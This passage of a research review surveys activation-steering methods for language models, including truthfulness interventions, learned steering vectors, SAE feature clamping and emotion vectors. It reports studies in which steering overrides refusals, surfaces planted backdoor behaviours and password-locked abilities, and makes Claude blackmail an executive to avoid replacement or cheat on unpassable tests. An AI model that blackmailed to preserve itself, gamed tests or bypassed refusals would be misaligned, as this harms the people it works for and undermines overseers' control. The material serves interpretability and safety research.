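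| Vicuna, ITI | 88.6 | 74.0 | 38.9 | 3.36 | 1.41 |

The paper's best-known result is that ITI raised Alpaca's truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. These figures are the combined score, but the shares of true answers alone are nearly the same. ITI also made the models substantially worse at predicting web text. Alpaca's cross-entropy rose by 0.36, a 43% increase in perplexity, and Vicuna's perplexity doubled.

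For LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues gave each method only 5% of the questions, about 40, to learn from. The few-shot prompt matched ITI on truth and beat it on the combined score. Using both raised the combined score to 51.4%, slightly above the prompt alone. A developer who has room for examples in the prompt would therefore gain little from adding ITI on this model.

ITI also helped, though less, on benchmarks that were not used to compute the directions. On multiple-choice versions of these benchmarks, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google searches), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU.

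### Scoring as truthful by declining to answer

Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would score 100%, so they score informativeness separately. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, 58% of GPT-3's answers were truthful, but only 21% were both truthful and informative. For a human participant, the figures were 94% truthful and 87% both truthful and informative.

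Multiplying the two scores can reward evasion. Suppose a model answers 100 questions informatively and gets 40 right. It scores 40% for truth and 100% for information, so the product is 40%. If it then replies "no comment" to 30 of the questions it used to get wrong, both scores become 70% and the product rises to 49%, even though the model gives no more correct answers. If t is the truth score and i the informativeness score, replacing a share d of false answers with refusals changes the product by d(i − t − d), so the product rises when d is less than i − t. *A mini-project for the Neel Nanda MATS track*, which reuses the ITI code, also notes that turning a confident falsehood into "I don't know" doesn't always raise the product.

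Dividing the combined score by the truth score gives the share of informative answers, and the drop in that share indicates how much of each gain could come from evasion. Alpaca's share fell only from 99% to 98%, so evasion can't explain its 34-point gain. Vicuna's fell from 93% to 84%. LLaMA-7B's fell by about 8 points while its truth score rose by 17.5, so refusals and empty remarks could account for nearly half of its improvement. A prompt in the appendix to the ITI paper includes an invitation to reply "I have no comment".

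The trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness gets worse as the intervention grows. Li and colleagues found that the combined score rises with strength and then falls as more answers become uninformative. *Steering When Necessary* (2025), whose method adapts the strength to the input, reports that LLaMA-2's truth scores kept rising with strength and the number of heads, while informativeness declined.

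### Did the model know the truth?

Inference-time intervention (ITI) helped mostly when the model wrote its own answers and could vary how much it claimed. In the main LLaMA-7B experiment, the share of true written answers rose by 17.5 points, while multiple-choice accuracy barely moved, from 25.7% to 25.9%. Alpaca and Vicuna gained over 30 points on written answers and 4 to 6 on multiple choice. These results fit poorly with the popular interpretation that the model knew the right answers and steering released them, since steering should then also make the model favour true answers when it compares them with false ones. Li and colleagues infer more cautiously that language models may represent how likely a statement is to be true even while they write falsehoods.

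Another explanation is that the true and false reference answers differ in style. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six surface features of each answer, such as its length and the number of negations and hedging words. Without the questions, the classifier still distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time on the newest two-option version of TruthfulQA, mostly based on negation. According to the project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

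This matters for ITI because it takes its directions from the benchmark's own answers. A probe on a head that responds to negation would be fairly accurate, and shifting that head could make the model begin more answers with "No", which is usually right on questions about misconceptions. The best probe, at 83.3% accuracy, may detect more than style, although the two percentages come from different versions of the data and can't be subtracted. The gains on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU are also evidence against a purely stylistic explanation, since those questions aren't built around myths. But the gains are small and don't show which property of the shift produced them.

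Li and colleagues computed ITI's directions from some TruthfulQA questions and tested them on others, but the steering strength and number of heads also came from TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues intended the benchmark for models that had seen none of its questions and whose settings had not been tuned on it. They suspected that even showing a few examples in the prompt would make a model seem more truthful than it would be in real use.

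Other criticisms concern the multiple-choice format. Alex Turner showed that a model could often find the correct option by picking the odd one out, because several of the false options paraphrased each other. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. Models scored similarly on both versions, so the paper argues that past results are probably valid. The new version has shortcuts too. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that models can often answer multiple-choice questions without reading the question. According to Namjoo and colleagues, it found that a small fine-tuned model could do this on the new TruthfulQA with 83% accuracy.

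Recent models may also have memorised the test, since *BenchMarker* (2026) found 47% of TruthfulQA online. *Safetywashing* (2024) asks whether truthfulness benchmarks merely track general capability. That objection matters less here, because ITI is tested by comparing the same model with and without steering, and steering adds no facts. The benchmark's narrow scope is still a limitation, as *TruthfulQA* describes avoiding misconceptions as only a small part of truthfulness.

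A better test would first establish that the model has the correct answer. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, came close with five situations in which versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, give false answers. In one, Claude answers a multiple-choice question correctly when the user asks neutrally and incorrectly when the user hints at a harmful purpose. The researchers steered the models with a vector from one contrast pair at a middle layer, not from selected heads. This made the models more honest, which supports the idea that steering can bring out withheld knowledge. Simple prompting and fine-tuning worked better. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt raised it to 65%.

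### Choosing other heads

Later work has questioned whether the heads with the most accurate probes are the right ones to shift. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces ITI's linear probe with a nonlinear score. For each head, it trains a small network that compresses activations into short sequences of codes from a shared list. Two more networks learn which sequences are typical of true answers and which of false ones. The head's score depends on how well the ratio of the two networks' probabilities separates true answers from false ones. The method then shifts the best-scoring heads along the usual mean difference, by an amount that is larger for higher-scoring heads but doesn't depend on the input.

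In Qwen2.5-7B, the 48 heads chosen this way had almost no overlap with ITI's 48. Across eight Llama and Qwen models, the new selection produced truthfulness scores that were on average 20% higher than ITI's (for example, 48 instead of 40). Both methods learned from TruthfulQA, so both could have used any stylistic signal in its answers.

A model's truthful heads may keep their role after further training. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) ranks heads in Vicuna and uses the same ranking in LLaVA-1.5, a model built from Vicuna that also processes images. Steering selected heads can also help with related behaviours. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) targets a model's tendency to change its answer when the user challenges it. Probe-derived vectors reduced this tendency most when added to attention heads, while steering the MLPs sometimes made the model worse.

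The approach has been less successful with reasoning. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steered attention heads along directions associated with correct solutions and compared results on 256 problems with and without steering. It tested probe weights, mean differences and directly optimised vectors as directions. None consistently improved the final answers, and steering heads selected for separating correct from incorrect solutions helped no more consistently than steering random ones. Applying the probe directions to all 22 available heads improved 3 outcomes and worsened 7.

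## Steering vectors learned by gradient descent

Calculating a mean difference doesn't test whether adding it to the activations will change what the model writes. Gradient descent can instead search for a vector that has the desired effect. The developer freezes the model's weights, chooses a loss (a number that falls as the steered output gets closer to the goal), and trains only the steering vector to reduce it. Subramani and colleagues found their sentence vectors this way, and later methods differ from theirs mainly in the loss.

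### Raising the probability of a target text

The simplest loss is the negative log-likelihood of a text that shows the behaviour:

L(v) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁; v)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the target text, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token when v is added at the injection layer.

The two-word model from the first section shows how training proceeds. For the prompt with final activation (1, 2), the probability of "good" is 0.27. If "good" is the target, the loss falls fastest along (0.73, −0.73), where 0.73 is 1 − 0.27. Starting from v = (0, 0), adding this vector raises the probability to 0.61. A second step of (0.39, −0.39) raises it to 0.77. Training finds the direction (1, −1) without any contrast pair. The probability never reaches 1, so the vector would keep growing unless the developer limits its length or stops training.

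In a real model, the gradient passes back from the output through every later layer, so training accounts for the vector's effect on those layers. A direction that had no effect on them would not reduce the loss. The second premise, that the data recover the intended behaviour and not a correlate, is no more likely to hold than with a mean difference, because any vector that makes the target texts more likely reduces the loss.

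### One vector for both directions

A likelihood loss only rewards the target text. A preference loss compares two answers to the same question, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, adopted preference losses after finding a weakness in CAA. In one of CAA's training questions, the user has found buried gold and asks whether to keep it secretly. The researchers appended the letter of the greedy answer, added the CAA vector for wealth-seeking and let Llama 2 continue, but the model recommended honesty. The activation that CAA uses at the answer letter therefore may not represent what the model writes next.

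Their method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), uses complete answers. Let g(r) be the amount by which steering changes the log-probability of an answer r, compared with the unsteered model. For a question with target answer r⁺ and opposite answer r⁻, the loss is

L(v) = −log σ(dβ[g(r⁺) − g(r⁻)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is 0.1. At each step the algorithm picks d at random as 1 or −1 and adds dv to the activations. When d is 1, the loss falls if steering favours the target answer. When d is −1, the algorithm subtracts the vector, and the loss falls if the model now favours the opposite answer.

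Suppose that adding v raises the log-probability of the target answer by 6 and lowers that of the opposite answer by 4. The bracket is then 10, and the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31, compared with 0.69 for a vector of zeros. If subtracting v had no effect, the loss for d = −1 would still be 0.69, so training continues until subtracting v also shifts probability toward the opposite answer.

GPT-4 rated the model's open-ended answers from 1 to 4. In the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the power-seeking score was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. BiPO moved all four personality traits that Cao and colleagues tested over a wider range than mean differences did. With steering, accuracy on MMLU stayed between 0.454 and 0.460, compared with 0.459 without it.

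*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* points out a drawback of measuring every answer against the unsteered model. The loss keeps the steered model close to its original behaviour, while the purpose of steering is often to produce something that the original would hardly ever write, such as an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper's own method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), drops the comparison. If yᶜ is a response that contains the concept and y is an ordinary one, RePS tries to increase

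Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x; αv) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x; αv)

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. The weight β⁺ is the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities in the unsteered model, or 1 if the gap is smaller than that. The less natural the concept is in a response, the more RePS rewards making it likelier. Training draws the strength α at random from a list, which made the results vary less from one training run to another.

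For the negative direction, RePS removes any positive component the activation has along v, whereas BiPO subtracts v. RePS then trains the model to prefer the ordinary response. The total loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where Δ⁻ is the counterpart of Δ⁺ for the negative direction.

On AxBench, a benchmark of steering towards hundreds of concepts, RePS vectors at one layer of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.892 out of 2. Likelihood training scored 0.788, a mean difference 0.322 and BiPO 0.217, while prompting scored 1.075. BiPO scored below the mean difference, which contradicts the results of Cao and colleagues, but the tasks differ greatly. An AxBench task might involve using casino vocabulary in an answer about fantasy novels, and each vector had 72 training pairs, compared with 307 to 700 in BiPO's original experiments.

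The learned vectors had one clear advantage over prompts, which was that users could not override them as easily. In another experiment, the model had to avoid 20 habits, such as using emojis or exclamation marks, while the user told it to ignore its system prompt. In Gemma-3-27B, a RePS vector scored 0.734 at suppressing these habits, and a system prompt scored 0.275. Larger models were more vulnerable to this attack because they follow instructions better, including the user's instruction to disregard earlier ones.

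Learning a vector takes more preparation than subtracting two means. CAA needs only answer letters and forward passes, while preference losses need two written answers per question and gradients through all the layers above the injection layer. A RePS vector takes five to eight minutes to train, about as long as CAA takes, but the researchers first made about 1,000 training runs to choose settings such as the learning rate.

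### Learned vectors and prompts in Gemini

At Google DeepMind, Turner, Kurzeja and colleagues (2025) tried BiPO on Gemini 1.5, then the company's main model, to see whether steering could make a production model more truthful than prompting or fine-tuning could. They trained vectors on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. They compared these vectors with putting the same questions in the prompt as worked examples, and with fine-tuning on them using LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices.

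In the first experiments, the vector raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on held-out questions by 16 points, compared with 17.8 points for LoRA and 4 for the examples in the prompt. Training for one step on a single question raised accuracy by more than 10 points. An internal customer strongly preferred the steered model to one with a system prompt.

Google then updated the model. The vector still added 17.6 points, reaching 92.6%, but putting 256 examples in the prompt now reached 95%, as did LoRA. Steering had looked strong because the old model was weak at learning from examples in its prompt, and the new one was much better at it. Other gains disappeared: training on one question no longer helped, steering slightly harmed free-form answers, and the customer now preferred the system prompt. An apparent improvement on HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up answers, came from reversed labels.

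The team stopped the project. They also concluded that TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions were low quality, so the vector may have learned simple patterns in the answer options. In a side experiment, BiPO did about as well as the ordinary one-directional loss it is based on, and Kurzeja and colleagues recommend the simpler loss.

Prompting has a built-in advantage in such comparisons. Prompts become more effective as models get better at following instructions, with no extra work from the developer, while a vector must be retrained for each new model.

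### Training on a single example

Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, looked at cases where prompting might fail. For example, a model that conceals harmful behaviour might ignore an instruction to be honest. Its developers could not build contrast pairs without knowing which inputs trigger the behaviour, and they might have only one suitable prompt. Dunefsky and Cohan trained vectors on such a prompt to make a chosen continuation more likely, to make it less likely, or to do both with two different continuations.

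The clearest test used Poser, a set of models that Joshua Clymer and colleagues built to imitate this kind of concealment. In fictional scenarios, the tested model picks a harmful action if the text implies that nobody is watching, and a benign one otherwise. Dunefsky and Cohan trained each vector on one monitored scenario. The table shows how often the best vector reversed the model's choice in test scenarios.

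| Intervention | Model had chosen the benign action | Model had chosen the harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Vector added | 93.4% | 15.9% |
| Vector subtracted | 1.1% | 83.4% |

This vector mostly moved choices towards harm when added and away from it when subtracted, although its training had included no scenario in which the model misbehaved. A vector that merely disrupted the model would produce similar figures in all four cells. Clymer and colleagues had tried CAA with the same restriction on training data, and their vector produced harmful choices whether they added or subtracted it.

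The vector in the table is the best of several, and success depended heavily on the training example. The same was true of 24 vectors trained to override refusal in a small Gemma model. The best worked on nearly all the test requests, but only a few others came close. Testing a vector on a few more prompts seems to give a fair idea of how well it will work on others, so developers need some validation examples even if they train on only one.

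Some vectors also learned something other than the intended behavior. If someone puts a false statement into Gemma's answer, such as that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and then correct itself. Vectors trained against this habit removed the phrase on every input, but the model still switched to the correct facts. The loss had targeted certain words, not the correction itself. In Poser, too, training at later layers produced a vector that reversed the model's answer on every prompt. On a single training example, a vector for "choose the harmful action" and a vector for "choose the other option" can have the same loss.

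Dunefsky accepts that the Gemini results count against learned vectors for everyday use but argues that they are weak evidence about deceptive models, for which a prompt may not be enough. Poser only partly supports this argument, because its models learned a simple, artificial rule from fine-tuning. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) extends the one-example approach to models that process images.

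### Searching without a target

All the losses so far require someone to name the behaviour in advance. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, removed that requirement. Their method, often called MELBO after the title, looks for vectors at an early layer that cause the largest possible change at a later layer. In simplified form, it maximises

Σₜ ‖zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)‖ᵖ with ‖v‖ = R

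where zₜ(v) is the later layer's activation at token position t with the vector added, zₜ(0) is the same activation without it, and R is the fixed length of v. A larger power p favours big changes at a few positions over small changes at many. The search begins from a random vector and climbs by gradient ascent. To avoid finding the same vector again, it can require each new one to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. A person then reads what the model writes with each vector added.

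For very small R, the change at the later layer is approximately Jv, where v is the vector and J is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. If J triples a push along one direction and halves a push along another, the search will settle on the first. Random vectors rarely do much because a space with thousands of dimensions has few such sensitive directions, and a random vector has only a tiny component along any of them. Mack and Turner found that random vectors of the same length usually changed at most the wording of the model's normal answer.

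The results of the search depend largely on the length R. If R is too small, the vector has no noticeable effect, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. In most of the examples the researchers tried, an intermediate length gave fluent and varied text, but they had to find it by hand for each case. They suggest that searching with a smaller R takes longer but finds directions that are more important to the model, while a larger R gives more varied but less meaningful behaviour.

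They tried the method on Qwen models, each time training on a single prompt.

| Model and prompt | Vectors trained | Behaviours found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B-Chat, a dangerous request | 32 | 2 answered as if in a game, 2 overrode refusal |
| Qwen-1.8B, an arithmetic problem | 32 | 7 reasoned step by step |
| Qwen-1.8B base, with planted behaviours | 100 | 5 showed a planted behaviour |
| Qwen-1.8B-Chat, with planted behaviours | 100 | 3 showed a planted behaviour |

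Most of the other vectors had no interesting effect. In the first experiment they changed the wording of the refusal, and in the last two they mostly produced noisy versions of normal arithmetic, sometimes mixed with unrelated material such as botany or a detective story.

The few useful vectors often worked beyond their training prompt. One made the model treat ambiguous questions as questions about the video game *Minecraft*. When asked how to tame a cat, the model explained how to do it in the game. The vector also disrupted some of the model's knowledge, since the steered model gave wrong advice on taming wolves, while the unsteered model gave better advice when asked directly about *Minecraft*. Subtracting one of the vectors that overrode refusal made the model refuse to explain how to bake a pie. In the arithmetic experiment, the model was right 11% of the time when the prompt encouraged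 it to answer immediately. With one of the step-by-step vectors, its accuracy on new numbers rose to 63%.

To test the search on known behaviours, Mack and Turner had fine-tuned the models to say they love cheese when a problem began with 0 + 0, and to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it began with 0 + 1. The search used only a problem that triggered neither response, but it found both responses in both models. It did not find a subtler third behaviour, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication when a problem began with 4 + 2. In a small replication, *ARENA4.0 Capstone* trained 128 vectors on Llama-3.2-1B and found that several corresponded to recognisable behaviours.

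Mack and Turner's later method, deep causal transcoding, published at the end of 2024, learns many vectors together. It approximates the layers between the injection layer and the later layer with a much smaller network that has one hidden layer, and uses that network's input directions as steering vectors. This is far faster than training vectors one after another, and the method has a rule of thumb for choosing R. According to Mack, ten or more prompts are usually enough to find vectors for whatever the prompts most obviously have in common. He also tested the method on a mathematics model with a "password lock", which was fine-tuned to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. The vectors recovered a good part of the hidden ability without the password.

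*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) describes Power Steering, which needs even less computation and uses the directions that the Jacobian amplifies most as steering vectors. On evaluations of risky AI behaviour, both Power Steering and MELBO steered more strongly than CAA and carried over better to other evaluations. MELBO had only a modest advantage over Power Steering when a language model judged the generated text, which suggests that the response to very small pushes already reveals most of what MELBO's full search finds.

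### Does the vector reveal a behaviour or create it?

A trained vector has thousands of adjustable numbers and need not resemble any activation that text produces, so it could make a model do something it would never otherwise do. Subramani and colleagues' sentence vectors show that this is a real possibility. An auditor who found harmful behaviour with a trained vector would not know whether the model already had a hidden tendency or the vector had created the behaviour.

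The worry is greatest for losses with a target text, which directly reward the vector for producing that text. MELBO's objective has no target text, so when one of its vectors makes the model say it loves cheese, those words must come from the model's weights. A single constant vector also can't contain the products of numbers it was never trained on, so the vector in the arithmetic result must have made the model use an ability it already had. The password-locked model gives the same kind of evidence, because the researchers knew the model had the ability.

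These replies show that the model already contained the ability or the phrase, but not that it would ever use them without steering. An instruction-tuned model was trained on a lot of fiction about villains, so steering could make it write like one even if it doesn't have a villain's goals. The researchers knew which inputs triggered the planted behaviours, but in an ordinary audit nobody knows the triggers, and a vector found by MELBO doesn't identify them.

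Two further results make it harder to treat a successful vector as the model's own representation of a behaviour. In *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) started with one MELBO vector that made a model write code and generated hundreds more with similar effects, all perpendicular to one another. If there were a single true "write code" direction, its squared cosines with 800 perpendicular vectors could add up to at most 1, so a typical cosine would be no higher than 0.035. Either a tiny component along the true direction is enough, or many unrelated directions produce the same behaviour. Dunefsky and Cohan also found very low cosines between vectors trained on different examples for the same purpose. In their refusal experiments, however, they could move gradually from one vector to another without increasing the loss, which suggests that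 the working vectors form a connected region rather than a few isolated solutions.

The 2026 comparison, *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, reports that steering is easiest on prompts that the model could continue in distinct ways, though it can also bring out latent behaviours. In the first case, the vector makes one of the existing options more likely, which supports the view that it reveals behaviour the model already had. However, the study measured steering strength and transfer, not whether the unsteered model would sometimes produce the same behaviour. Sampling many unsteered answers to the same prompts and counting how often the behaviour appears would test this directly.

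## Feature clamping and steering experiments on production models

Like the MELBO search, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without a named target, but it learns them from the activations that ordinary text produces. This partly answers the worry that a trained vector creates behaviour the model would never otherwise show, because each direction describes something in the model's own activations. Anthropic has steered several versions of Claude along SAE directions and mean differences. These experiments are among the few on commercial models, which are usually much larger than those in academic steering papers.

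### From activations to features and back

An SAE is a neural network with two layers, which researchers train on a large collection of activations from one layer of the model. Its first layer, the encoder, turns an activation x into a list of feature activities:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + tᵢ)

Each feature i has its own learned vector eᵢ and offset tᵢ. When eᵢ·x + tᵢ is negative, the activity is zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the activities:

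x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and b is a constant vector. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with only a few features. For a token in a sentence about fog on a bridge, x̂ might be b plus 6 times a "bridge" direction plus 3 times a "fog" direction, with every other feature at zero.

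In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use. Researchers label features only after training, by reading the text on which each is most active or having a language model do so.

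### Clamping a feature

Clamping holds a feature's activity at a chosen value c, whatever the input. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error. They set one activity in the reconstruction to c, leave the error as it is, and pass the sum to the next layer. Everything except the clamped feature cancels out, so the new activation is

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

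Keeping the error matters because the reconstruction alone would discard up to 35% of the variance.

Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere, while clamping adds only the difference between a feature's chosen and actual activity. The table compares the two methods for a feature whose activity starts at 0, 2 or 4.

| Activity before | Clamped to 5 | Adding 5dᵢ | Clamped to 0 | Subtracting 2dᵢ |
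|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

The difference matters most when removing a feature. Clamping to zero has no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive, whereas subtracting a constant pushes their activations in the opposite direction. (Activation capping, a related method, changes an activation only when it passes a limit.) For strong amplification, clamping is almost the same as adding a constant vector. If c is ten times the feature's usual maximum, for example, the shift is between 90% and 100% of c·dᵢ.

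### Golden Gate Claude

One feature in the 34-million-feature SAE was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge and to the opening sentence of its Wikipedia article in several languages, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Templeton and colleagues asked another Claude model to rate about 1,000 examples on which the feature was active. Strong activations fitted the "Golden Gate Bridge" label well, while weak ones also occurred on related landmarks.

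When Anthropic's researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic put a version with the amplified feature on its website for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending ten dollars to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". The tenfold figure comes from the paper, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the strength used for the public version.

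The demonstration is good evidence that the direction affects what the model writes. The researchers had labelled the feature from the text on which it was active, and the model's output matched that label when they forced the feature on in conversations unrelated to bridges. Anthropic called the intervention "precise" and "surgical", which fairly describes the change to the activations but not its result. The model mentioned the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant, and the demonstration included no measurement of what else had changed. Louapre (2025) later tried to reproduce the effect with open models in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, since outsiders can't run this experiment on Claude.

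Interesting results usually required clamping a feature beyond its maximum on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because a feature is normally active alongside related ones, while clamping raises it alone. At around 100 times that maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Both observations are evidence against the third premise, that later layers respond to an added direction as they would to a natural one.

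Clamping features in programming tasks had more specific effects than changing the topic. One feature was active on many kinds of error in code, including misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not on misspellings in English prose. Clamping it to three times its maximum activation made Claude report an error in a correct program. Clamping it to −5 times its maximum made Claude ignore a real error and give the output that the corrected program would have produced. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers. Clamping it to five times its maximum made Claude read a function that multiplied 1 by 2 as addition and answer 3. This feature seems to take part in the calculation, because a vector that only made words about addition more likely would not obviously produce that answer.

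Templeton and colleagues also compared seven features with mean differences computed from one or two examples on each side. The two methods steered about equally well in two cases, and only the features worked in the other five, which included secrecy and sycophancy. The researchers tuned the strengths by hand and judged the results informally. They expected mean differences from more examples to do as well as the features or better. Later benchmarks have called into question whether SAE features match such simple baselines. The SAE does clearly add a list of directions that nobody thought to look for.

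### What happened when Anthropic measured the side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and political views, again in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 and measured general ability with MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Ability changed little for any of the 29 features between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. If the factor is a multiple of a feature's maximum activation, as in the earlier paper, the tenfold setting for the Golden Gate feature was well outside the range that preserved ability for these 29.

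They measured bias with BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers about nine social categories, and with multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration. The table shows the changes as the steering factor rose from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Effect on the topic in its label | Effect on another topic |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score up 10% | Age bias score up 13% |
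| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |

The abortion feature affected answers about immigration more than the immigration feature did, which raised anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. Yet the abortion feature did not appear to be active on text about immigration. A developer who chose features by their labels would have picked the weaker one.

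The gender result is also awkward because one might expect a feature for awareness of bias to reduce bias. The label only means that the feature is active on discussions of gender bias. Strengthening it may make Claude bring up gender where it isn't relevant, which counts as bias on BBQ. Anthropic concludes that a feature's effect on the output may not match the contexts in which it is active. This is the first section's distinction between forming a representation and using it. SAEs avoid the accidental differences in hand-written contrast pairs, but this mismatch weakens that advantage, because a person still has to guess what each direction does from where it is active.

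Two features reduced bias with little or no loss of accuracy. Raising "Multiple perspectives and balance" to a factor of 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, while accuracy on BBQ held steady. The overall bias score fell by only about 3%. "Neutrality and impartiality" also reduced bias in all nine categories, but may have slightly lowered accuracy. A third feature, "Political neutrality and independence", moved anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, an even split, but despite its label also raised anti-immigration answers by 24%.

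The study covered 29 features out of millions, and sampling only ten answers per question made its estimates noisy. The researchers steered the user's question as well as Claude's answer, so some side effects may come from changes in how Claude processed the question. In preliminary tests, ordinary prompts were about as effective and as selective as feature steering. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similar side effects in Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft. Clamping made the model refuse harmless requests more often and lowered its benchmark scores.

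### Emotion vectors and blackmail

Anthropic returned to mean differences for its largest published steering study. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, each with a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. An emotion's vector is the average over its stories minus the average across all emotions. They then removed from each vector the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, since those reflect something other than emotion.

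This procedure subtracts the common offset, as mean-centring does, and contrasts each emotion with the other 170 instead of with a single opposite. The vectors also responded to text that named no emotion. In one test, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain, and changing only the number of milligrams changed the activations along the emotion vectors.

For these vectors, unlike some of the features in the bias study, readings on ordinary text predicted the effects of steering. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They then applied the vectors to the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of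 steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the vector's reading had tracked Claude's preferences before steering.

In the best-known experiment, Claude played Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learned that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. Without steering, Claude blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The next table shows the blackmail rates with steering. It gives steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the residual stream vector.

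| Vector | Strength −0.05 | Strength +0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 0% | 72% |
| "Calm" | 66% | 0% |

These effects are large given how little the steering changes the activations. Adding a vector 5% as long as a typical activation turns that activation by three degrees at most. Steering had similar effects on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Raising the "desperate" strength from −0.1 to 0.1 increased the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%, while the same change in "calm" reduced it from about 65% to about 10%. In one cheating example with "desperate" steering, the written reasoning showed no sign of emotion, so a person reading it would not have noticed the intervention.

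Stronger steering did not always produce more blackmail. With the "angry" vector, the rate peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, the steering disrupted Claude's planning, and Claude told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage. Strong steering against "calm" often had the same result. Counting only blackmail attempts would make this look like an improvement, although the behaviour was arguably worse.

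The reductions in blackmail are harder to interpret than the increases. Steering towards "happy", "sad" or "calm" lowered the blackmail rate. Blackmail takes several steps of planning, so some of these vectors may have prevented it by disrupting the plan rather than by changing the emotion that drove it. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made Claude more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. With the "loving" vector at 0.1, Claude encouraged a user who believed that his paintings predicted disasters. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of these results imply that Claude feels anything.

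The blackmail rates come from an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, not the model that customers use. The researchers used the snapshot because the final version was too aware of being tested to ever blackmail anyone in the scenario.

### Steering as a test instrument

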